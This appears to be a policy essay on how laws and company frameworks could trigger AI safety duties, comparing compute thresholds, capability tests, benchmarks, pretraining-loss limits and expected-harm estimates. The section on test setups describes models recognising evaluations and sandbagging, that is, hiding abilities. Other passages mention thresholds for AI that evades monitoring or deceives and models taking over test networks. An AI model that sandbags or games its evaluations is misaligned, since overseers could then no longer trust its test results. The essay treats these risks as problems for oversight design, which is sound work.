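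At that sixfold annual rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ 6^t after t years, which falls below 10^25 after about 15 months. If the US threshold were lowered from 10^26 to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, models as capable as those now at 10^26 would therefore fall below it again after about 15 months. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, this would take about 25 months. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, and at twentyfold a year it would take about nine months.

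These calculations assume that an algorithmic improvement helps small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many help large runs more. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. To the extent that real improvements behave this way, dangerous abilities will reach small models more slowly than the formula implies.

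Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. Heim and Koessler put the growth at about fourfold a year since 2010. A legislature updating a threshold of 10^26 operations therefore has two possible aims, one that calls for raising the threshold and one that calls for lowering it.

| Years from now | Line that keeps covering today's 10^26 ability | Line that keeps pace with the largest runs |
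|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After two years, the two lines differ by a factor of 576. The falling line suits a danger that stays the same, such as help with a particular kind of weapon, but it would eventually cover models that thousands of people can afford to train. The rising line keeps the number of covered models manageable and includes those where new dangers are likely to appear first. It also stops covering models that pose only older dangers, on the assumption that society has learned to cope with them by then. Heim and Koessler recognise reasons to move the line in either direction, including how well defences have improved. If a legislature leaves the number unchanged, the rule covers more models each year, and the models just below the line become more capable.

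### Abilities that the count leaves out

Even an up-to-date compute threshold would miss some capable models, because a model's ability no longer depends only on the size of its own training run. Some kinds of training improve a model much more per operation than others. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI and its co-authors compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that they believe OpenAI built on GPT-4o. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Their best guess is that the additional training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. They estimate that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

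Part of that improvement came from letting the model work longer on each question. A user who gives a model a hundred times as long on a problem may get a much better answer from the same parameters, but training totals don't include the computation used to produce it. Tools such as a web browser or a programming environment have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training could then perform like one with between 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26, although its official count would barely change.

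Small models can also inherit ability from larger ones through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". Epoch cites the early example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, and its test results are weak evidence about dangerous abilities, but developers now use distillation for some of their main products. Current rules typically count only the compute used to train the student.

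Also counting the teacher's compute would put weak models above the threshold. Suppose a developer trained a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and distilled it into ten students, the smallest of which runs on a phone and can do little more than summarise emails. All ten would be above California's threshold if the teacher's compute counted, but otherwise the best student might be below it despite having most of the teacher's ability. Whether a student should be covered depends on how much of that ability it acquired, which training compute doesn't measure.

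Epoch's essay nevertheless suggests that compute may show which models deserve attention, even if it predicts their abilities poorly, because the most capable models will probably keep coming from the largest compute budgets. It says this could change if the compute that regulators count continues to account for less and less of what makes models capable.

### Would the alternatives burden small developers more?

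Defenders of compute thresholds argue that critics have no better alternative. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, responded to California's governor, who had questioned the thresholds and asked whether rules should look at actual risks instead. The article argued that measuring risk directly would require every developer to run expensive tests on every new model, which would ruin many start-ups but which the largest companies could easily afford. Most of the tests would also be wasted on obviously harmless models. The article proposed testing only models above a compute threshold and restricting only those that the tests showed to be dangerous.

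Testing only models above a training compute threshold saves money, but whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how many dangerous models the threshold misses. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, 20 of them dangerous, and a full set of tests costs $1 million per model. Testing them all would cost $1 billion. A threshold that selects 100 models would reduce the cost to $100 million, and much of the $900 million saved would go to small firms. The saving would be $450 million for each dangerous model missed if the threshold misses 2 of the 20, but only $90 million if it misses 10.

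If each missed model has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $1 billion loss that testing would have prevented, each miss has an expected cost of $100 million. The filter is then clearly worthwhile with two misses but produces a slight net loss with ten. The defenders' argument was therefore stronger in 2024, when the most capable models were consistently those with the most training compute. It weakens as the number of capable models below the threshold grows.

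The argument also assumes that the only alternative is to test every developer's models. A revenue threshold would spare small firms too, and California already has one. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the legislature addressed opponents' concerns while considering SB 53 by raising the revenue floor for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. But revenue is a poor sign of danger and cannot show which of a large company's models need testing. The defenders' case supports having some inexpensive filter, though not necessarily compute.

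How well a compute threshold protects small firms depends on where it is set. If an A100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its full speed, 10^25 FLOP costs about $45 million and 10^26 about $450 million. A threshold of 10^26 exempts nearly every start-up, but also most of the Claude models released in 2026. A threshold of 10^25 would cover more of those models, along with any start-up that can raise $45 million for a training run, and that price will fall as chips improve. Limiting the lower threshold to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, keeps small firms exempt, so compute is used only to select models.

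California may soon adopt rules without such an exemption. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. If "all" includes a company with six employees and a small model, this is the arrangement that Transformer warned against. The effect on such companies would then depend largely on the price of the tests, since a $2,000 test would only inconvenience a start-up, while a $1 million test could close it.

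## Do capability tests, benchmark scores or training loss work better?

A compute threshold measures the amount of computation used to train a model, so a developer that trains efficiently can build a dangerous model without crossing it. Rules can avoid this by basing thresholds on measurements of the model itself. Companies' own safety policies already tie duties to dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers could also use a benchmark score, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits on pretraining loss. Capability tests come closest to measuring danger, but interpreting their results takes judgement. A fixed benchmark score can be out of date within a year. Pretraining loss is easy to measure and available early, but it misses much of what makes recent models capable.

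### From a test result to a duty

A capability threshold describes an ability in words, so someone has to judge whether a model has it. The developer runs tests, compares the results with the description and often asks experts before deciding.

One threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain filters on dangerous requests, access controls for users exempt from the filters, and security against theft of the models' weights.

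Another threshold concerns AI research. A model crosses it if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, more compute and better algorithms normally improve models by a combined factor of 9 a year. Doubling the speed would produce two years of progress in one year, a factor of 81.

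Anthropic may already be near this threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggested in November that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If METR measures progress the same way Anthropic does, that estimate is exactly at the threshold, so a small error could determine whether the threshold has been met.

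Crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has listed the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors separately from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to take alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. It also says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

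Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2026 it added "tracked" levels below some of them (Rijo, *Google raises security to level 2+*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against both kinds of level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A lower level can give the company time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the critical one.

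OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which the company said in August 2026 it would revise, defines two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, on its own, find and build working zero-day exploits of any severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

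### What happened when Astra reached the line

OpenAI applied such a threshold to Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

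OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. By then the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Astra and the Hugging Face hack were both reasons for these steps. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computation needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

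The duties therefore began 25 days before OpenAI was confident that the model had the ability. Acting on "cannot rule out" makes sense under the C/L rule from the first section, because the possible losses far outweigh a few weeks' delay.

When OpenAI published the framework in 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI worked out many of these duties only after the trigger fired. It also ran the tests and judged the results itself. A company can choose to work this way, but a law would need to set the duties in advance and let someone outside the company check the finding.

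### How quickly a fixed score goes out of date

A standard test score is easier to check than a written description because anyone with access to the model and the test can repeat the measurement. However, models soon pass any fixed score.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on a wide range of subjects, stayed useful for longer than most benchmarks. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, when the test appeared, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A law written in 2020 with a threshold of 85% would have covered only the best models in 2023. Two years later, models of very different ability would have scored between 85% and 93%, too narrow a range to show much of the difference between them.

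AI models have reached top scores on recent tests within months of the tests' release. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve every environment in it, and the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

Models have quickly passed hacking tests too. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended practice network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. If a legislature had chosen the hardest network as its threshold that spring, OpenAI's best models could have been past it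 by winter.

An index that combines many tests stays useful longer than a single test, because its makers can add harder tests as models master the old ones. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the top score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, so a fixed threshold on the index would also become outdated. Scores also have a margin of error. Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, so a regulator with a threshold of 155 could not have been confident whether the model was above or below it.

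Margins of error widen as models approach the limit of a test. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would take on them. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of over a year of progress if time horizons double every four months, as METR's original data showed.

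Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI tests in one task, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. Open-ended tasks can show weaknesses that coding tests miss. But people have to grade them, so a developer near a threshold could dispute the grading in a way it couldn't dispute an automatic score.

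### Setup, budget and suspicion

The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. A rule with a 75% threshold would cover only Fable if it required the standard setup, but would also cover Astra if it accepted the adapted one. The rule would therefore have to specify the software around the model, the tools the model can use and how long it can work.

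The right test setup depends on what the score is for. In the UK institute's December test, the models had their safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. These conditions help to show how much a model can do at its most dangerous, but they are less useful for estimating what a customer could do against an actively defended network using a model with its safeguards on.

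Budgets matter because attackers can try again. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A tester who tries only once will usually record a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt on the institute's network was $168. At that price, 50 attempts would cost $8,400, which many criminals could afford.

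Models can also recognise tests. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or sandbag by deliberately hiding an ability. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks it is studying, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on it. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Low scores on capability tests are much less informative than high ones. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, at least in that setup. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers spent too little, or that the model held back. The developer may also prefer a low score, since it would avoid the obligations. So tests are more likely to miss an ability the model has than to find one it lacks. A rule can reduce these misses by requiring testers to try hard to draw out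 a model's abilities and requiring the developer to explain a low score.

### What loss measures, and what OpenAI proposed

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. Before reinforcement learning, developers give the model text that it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

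perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. Higher probabilities lower both figures. Software can calculate both without graders.

A loss threshold also reflects efficiency gains that a compute threshold does not, because a better algorithm produces a lower loss with the same computation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus, making this point in reply to OpenAI's proposal.

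Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use perplexity to inform shared safety standards. He believes that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text. Under his main proposal, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, developers would agree on a limit, using perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

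Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when loss on OpenAI's measure falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Crossing the range would have taken 11 months at the old rate, but takes less than seven weeks at the new one. If the milestone takes longer than that to reach, developers would have to agree on the limit well in advance and then stop when they reached it.

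### Four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the difficulties that Pachocki's own post acknowledges:

- Different developers' figures are hard to compare.
- A loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular danger that a test could detect.
- Loss leaves out improvements made after pretraining.
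- Nobody knows the lowest loss that a model could reach.

Losses are hard to compare across developers, partly because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the sum above is 120 for each. If one developer splits the passage into 150 tokens, its model's loss is 120 ÷ 150 = 0.8. If the other splits it into 200, its model's loss is 120 ÷ 200 = 0.6. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a limit on loss per token sooner. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, and defenders of the proposal replied that such adjustments are not hard. Developers would also need to use the same text. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it is unlikely to share with a competitor, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily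 assemble a shared dataset.

Training loss also leaves out the effects of later training, which is much harder to fix. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a span of almost three years. In that period the company's models learned to reason at length and became far better at mathematics and programming. A loss threshold slightly below GPT-4's level would have missed nearly all of these gains.

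### Same loss, different ability

On 4 December, Kaplan replied to Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf with loss data from both companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, which compare loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The two companies' losses can't be compared because each company measured loss on its own data.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
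|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss fell by about 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The three Sonnet models gained 10 points with almost no change in loss.

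A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with very low loss is almost certainly capable, but one with higher loss may be just as capable, or more so, after further training. A safety trigger needs an upper bound to guarantee that the models it permits are not dangerous.

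Supporters of a limit on loss could reply that loss measures a model's potential. GPT-4.5 might have overtaken o3 if OpenAI had given it the same reinforcement learning, so there could be a reason to stop such a model before it gets that training. This argument supports using loss as an early warning for one stage of training, but another measure would still have to cover what developers do next.

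According to a summary on the Japanese site oaoage, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test text, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan would instead combine an index of overall capability with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. This would cover more of what matters, but it would depend on the kinds of test that are becoming too easy for models or that models are learning to recognise.

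### Would a loss limit still be worth having?

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judge the proposal "good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They agree that it is incomplete, and think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

They also show how a developer could cheat. A highly capable model could be made to give zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. A single Z in the test text would then make its loss infinite, and the model would escape any trigger based on low loss. Auditors would notice this, but they might miss subtler tricks, and it isn't always clear what counts as cheating. For example, a developer might have a good reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would also change its loss. Davidmanheim thinks that perplexity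 is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

Larsen and colleagues' other main worry is that research would continue under the limit. Suppose developers stopped at a loss of 0.70 for a year but kept finding better algorithms. When the limit ended, or when one company broke it, they could use a year's worth of discoveries at once, and anyone who stole the discoveries could use them sooner. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict algorithmic research too. They support the limit even without that restriction, provided that a reasonable third party administers it, because a delay gives people more time to prepare and developers could improve the standard later.

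The proposal would work better as a temporary agreement among a few leading developers than as a law. Those developers can share a dataset, let auditors in and revise the limit every few months. A law with a permanent limit would have the same problem as a fixed test score, and would also miss most of the gains from reinforcement learning.

### Users and defences

None of these measures normally depends on who can use the model or how well potential victims can protect themselves. Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public over safety concerns, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Opening it to everyone would greatly increase exposure to its risks without changing its training loss or its score on a given test.

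A model with the same test score can lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on how many people have access and how well targets are defended. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 tries to break into a company's network with the model. If 5,000 vetted customers have access and networks are defended well enough that 1% of attacks succeed, the expected number of break-ins is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. If 100 million people have access and networks are so poorly defended that 20% of attacks succeed, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200.

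Company policies take some account of context. Anthropic's table of thresholds has the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry covers AI systems that can act on their own and deceive, if people rely on them heavily and they have extensive access to sensitive assets. An AI company could push a model over that threshold without further training by letting it help build and test its successor.

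## How can expected harm be estimated well enough to bind anyone?

Expected harm takes account of users and defences, but it can only be estimated before the harm happens. For AI, the estimates are still too rough to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. But they can help set test thresholds, and they can justify inexpensive duties, because widely different estimates often lead to the same decision about whether to impose them.

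### Risk limits behind test limits

Some other industries already limit estimated risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

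A similar limit for AI might bar a model from raising the yearly probability of a very costly cyberattack by more than a stated amount. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in such limits. They apply to harm directly, so they can't restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. They also allow one standard for different dangers, whereas separately written capability thresholds may permit far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. And a company that has set its limit in advance will find it harder to decide, after seeing a high estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

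They nevertheless recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for release decisions, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. Risk is hard to estimate because AI has caused few large incidents to learn from, and because the relevant information is split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about attackers and weaknesses in society's defences.

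One solution is to use risk estimates earlier, to help set the capability threshold. A company or regulator chooses an acceptable level of risk, maps the ways a model's abilities could lead to harm, and works out which level of ability would push the risk past the limit. Suppose a regulator will accept at most two extra break-ins at hospitals a year and expects 400 attempts a year with the model's help. The model may then raise the chance of success by at most 2 ÷ 400, or 0.5 percentage points, and testers would look for the score that corresponds to this increase.

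Koessler and colleagues would also give risk estimates a limited direct effect. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. A bad estimate would waste some time and money, but it wouldn't by itself ban a harmless model or clear a dangerous one.

### From attempts to dollars

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, carried out this kind of calculation for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they use the formula:

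expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The estimate starts with the harm each type of attack would do with AI, minus the harm it would do without AI. These differences are added up and multiplied by an exposure factor for the release condition, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through the company's servers.

The example starts with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues divide this among ten types of attack. For account theft, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which makes $80 billion. They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of the added attempts would succeed:

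80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

This counts only the added attempts, so no baseline needs to be subtracted. It also omits any help the model gives to attacks that would have happened anyway.

| Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by public access |
|---|---|---|
| High-volume crime that takes little skill, and attacks on smaller firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
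| Extortion and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Elite and state-level attacks | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare the total with $1 billion, a figure they take from the harm test in California's and New York's laws. The total would stay under that figure only if effective exposure fell below 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5%, of its level with public access. The release condition therefore largely determines whether the total reaches $1 billion.

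| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted customers varies because vetting stops some attackers better than others. A petty criminal will rarely pass an identity check, but a foreign intelligence service can set up a company that looks legitimate.

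### Which numbers anyone has measured

Only two of the main inputs have much evidence behind them. One is the $500 billion baseline, which Anterola and colleagues take from a study that combined British and American surveys of victims with figures on security spending. The baseline's 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report their losses.

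The other is the model's success rate against large companies. Anterola and colleagues set it at 60% because Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 runs, but they got 8.4% when they multiplied estimates for each stage of an attack on a real company. A simulation is only a rough guide to real attacks, and they leave the sevenfold difference unresolved. Using the lower figure would cut the added harm from these attacks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, but the total would fall only to $52.4 billion because most of it comes from low-skill crime.

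The rest are the authors' assumptions, including how many attempts AI adds and all the exposure factors. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack so that the total would be $500 billion. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. If better defences cancelled half of the added harm in the table's first row, the total would be $43.1 billion.

Anterola and colleagues therefore make only one strong claim about the amounts: public access would add more than $1 billion a year. Even with the lowest baseline in the interval, they estimate $13.6 billion. The claim is easy to believe because $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion. For the same reason, a trigger at that level would be nearly useless for telling models apart. They calculate that a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, and email would surely exceed the trigger too.

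A higher limit would need far more accurate estimates. Anterola and colleagues put the added harm at $55.9 billion for a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A limit of $60 billion would fall between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, but a 15% error in either model's estimate could put that model on the wrong side of the limit.

### A yearly total and a single disaster

The comparison with $1 billion also mixes different quantities, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. The state laws' figure is for property damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small losses.

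The same inputs lead to a very different answer to the legal question. Only two of the ten attack types average more than $1 billion in damage per success. Under the paper's assumptions, public access would add about 0.0026 successes a year of those two types combined, or one every 380 years. It would also add about one successful attack through software suppliers every three years. Those attacks average $500 million in damage, but some might exceed $1 billion. So a release that exceeds a yearly limit 68 times over might pose only a modest risk of the kind of disaster the laws describe.

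The baseline can change the result just as much. Suppose five companies are about to release equally capable models. Compared with a world without AI, each release could be blamed for the full $67.9 billion, or $339.5 billion in all, although criminals need only one model. Compared with a world where the other four are already available, each adds almost nothing, and all five pass. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected releases in the baseline could lead every company to act recklessly because it expects the others to. A law based on added harm would have to specify the baseline.

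### A common cyber floor

Anterola and colleagues propose a test result as the trigger. A developer would need stronger safeguards if its model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in even one run. The rule would fix the number of runs, the software around the model, and a budget of 100 million tokens per run.

The intervals below give the true success rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence. Anterola and colleagues report the interval for GPT-5.5, and the others use the same method.

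| Model | Release | Full completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (smaller budget) | August 2024 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

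An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview found 3 completions in 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5%, but there were too few runs to establish that.

The requirement that the lower end of the interval be above zero is meant to keep one lucky run from setting off the trigger, but it doesn't, because a single completion always puts the lower end above zero. The chance of setting off the trigger therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of setting it off in 10 runs and a 64% chance in 50.

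Anterola and colleagues justify the floor by noting that no model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first completions marked a real change in what models could do. They say the floor would stand even if someone revised the dollar figures. Not depending on those figures makes the floor easier to defend and check, but it also makes it a criteria-based trigger. Expected harm helps explain why the ability matters and how much the safeguards would have to achieve.

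In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as having High cyber capability under its own framework, and added safeguards and a program for vetted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the test, but the company's policy had no formal cyber threshold. The proposed shared floor would have required both companies to act. No regulator can yet enforce such a floor. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for falling short of a standard shared by the industry.

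Like the fixed test scores in the previous section, the floor has quickly become outdated and probably no longer separates the leading models from one another. Anterola and colleagues planned for this by proposing higher levels for models that find software flaws on their own and models that break into well-defended networks without help.

### Where there are no losses to count

For cybercrime, researchers can check an estimate against surveys and records of past attacks. Anterola and colleagues found no comparable data for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is no usable record of how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm results. They concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical estimate.

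Tests don't fill the gap either, because no single test is still difficult for the best models, accepted across companies, and broad enough to cover every step from planning to attack. Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people with relevant tasks come closest. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no margins of error, so the differences between models may be noise.

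AI that automates AI research has no precedent, and Anterola and colleagues abandon expected harm as the measure for it. Their trigger would fire if a model made AI progress at least five times as fast as its trend for at least three months. That adds (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months of progress, the same as Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress if the doubling lasts a year.

### Asking experts

Without a record of losses, an estimate has to come largely from people's judgement. A method from SaferAI, a research organisation, splits an attack into stages and uses the Delphi technique, in which specialists make separate estimates, see how the others answered, and revise their own. It also uses language models as simulated experts. A computer then draws a value for each stage from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to show how widely the final estimate could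 vary.

Such studies take a lot of work, and few exist. Anterola and colleagues borrowed estimates from an earlier set of nine cyberattack scenarios, only one of which had gone to a panel of human experts. The team did not use a formal expert process for its own figures.

Splitting the problem into stages makes each question easier, but disagreements about the stages compound. Suppose one expert gives each stage of a five-stage attack an 80% chance of success, and another gives each stage 50%. The first would put the chance of the whole attack succeeding at about 33%, and the second at about 3%.

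How much this matters depends on what the duty costs. Suppose somebody is certain to attempt the attack, success would cause a $5 billion loss, and the duty would prevent it. By the C/L rule from the first section, $5 million of testing is worth requiring if the attack's chance of success is above 0.1%, so both experts should support it. Blocking the model at a cost of $500 million is worthwhile only if that chance is above 10%, so the experts would disagree about it.

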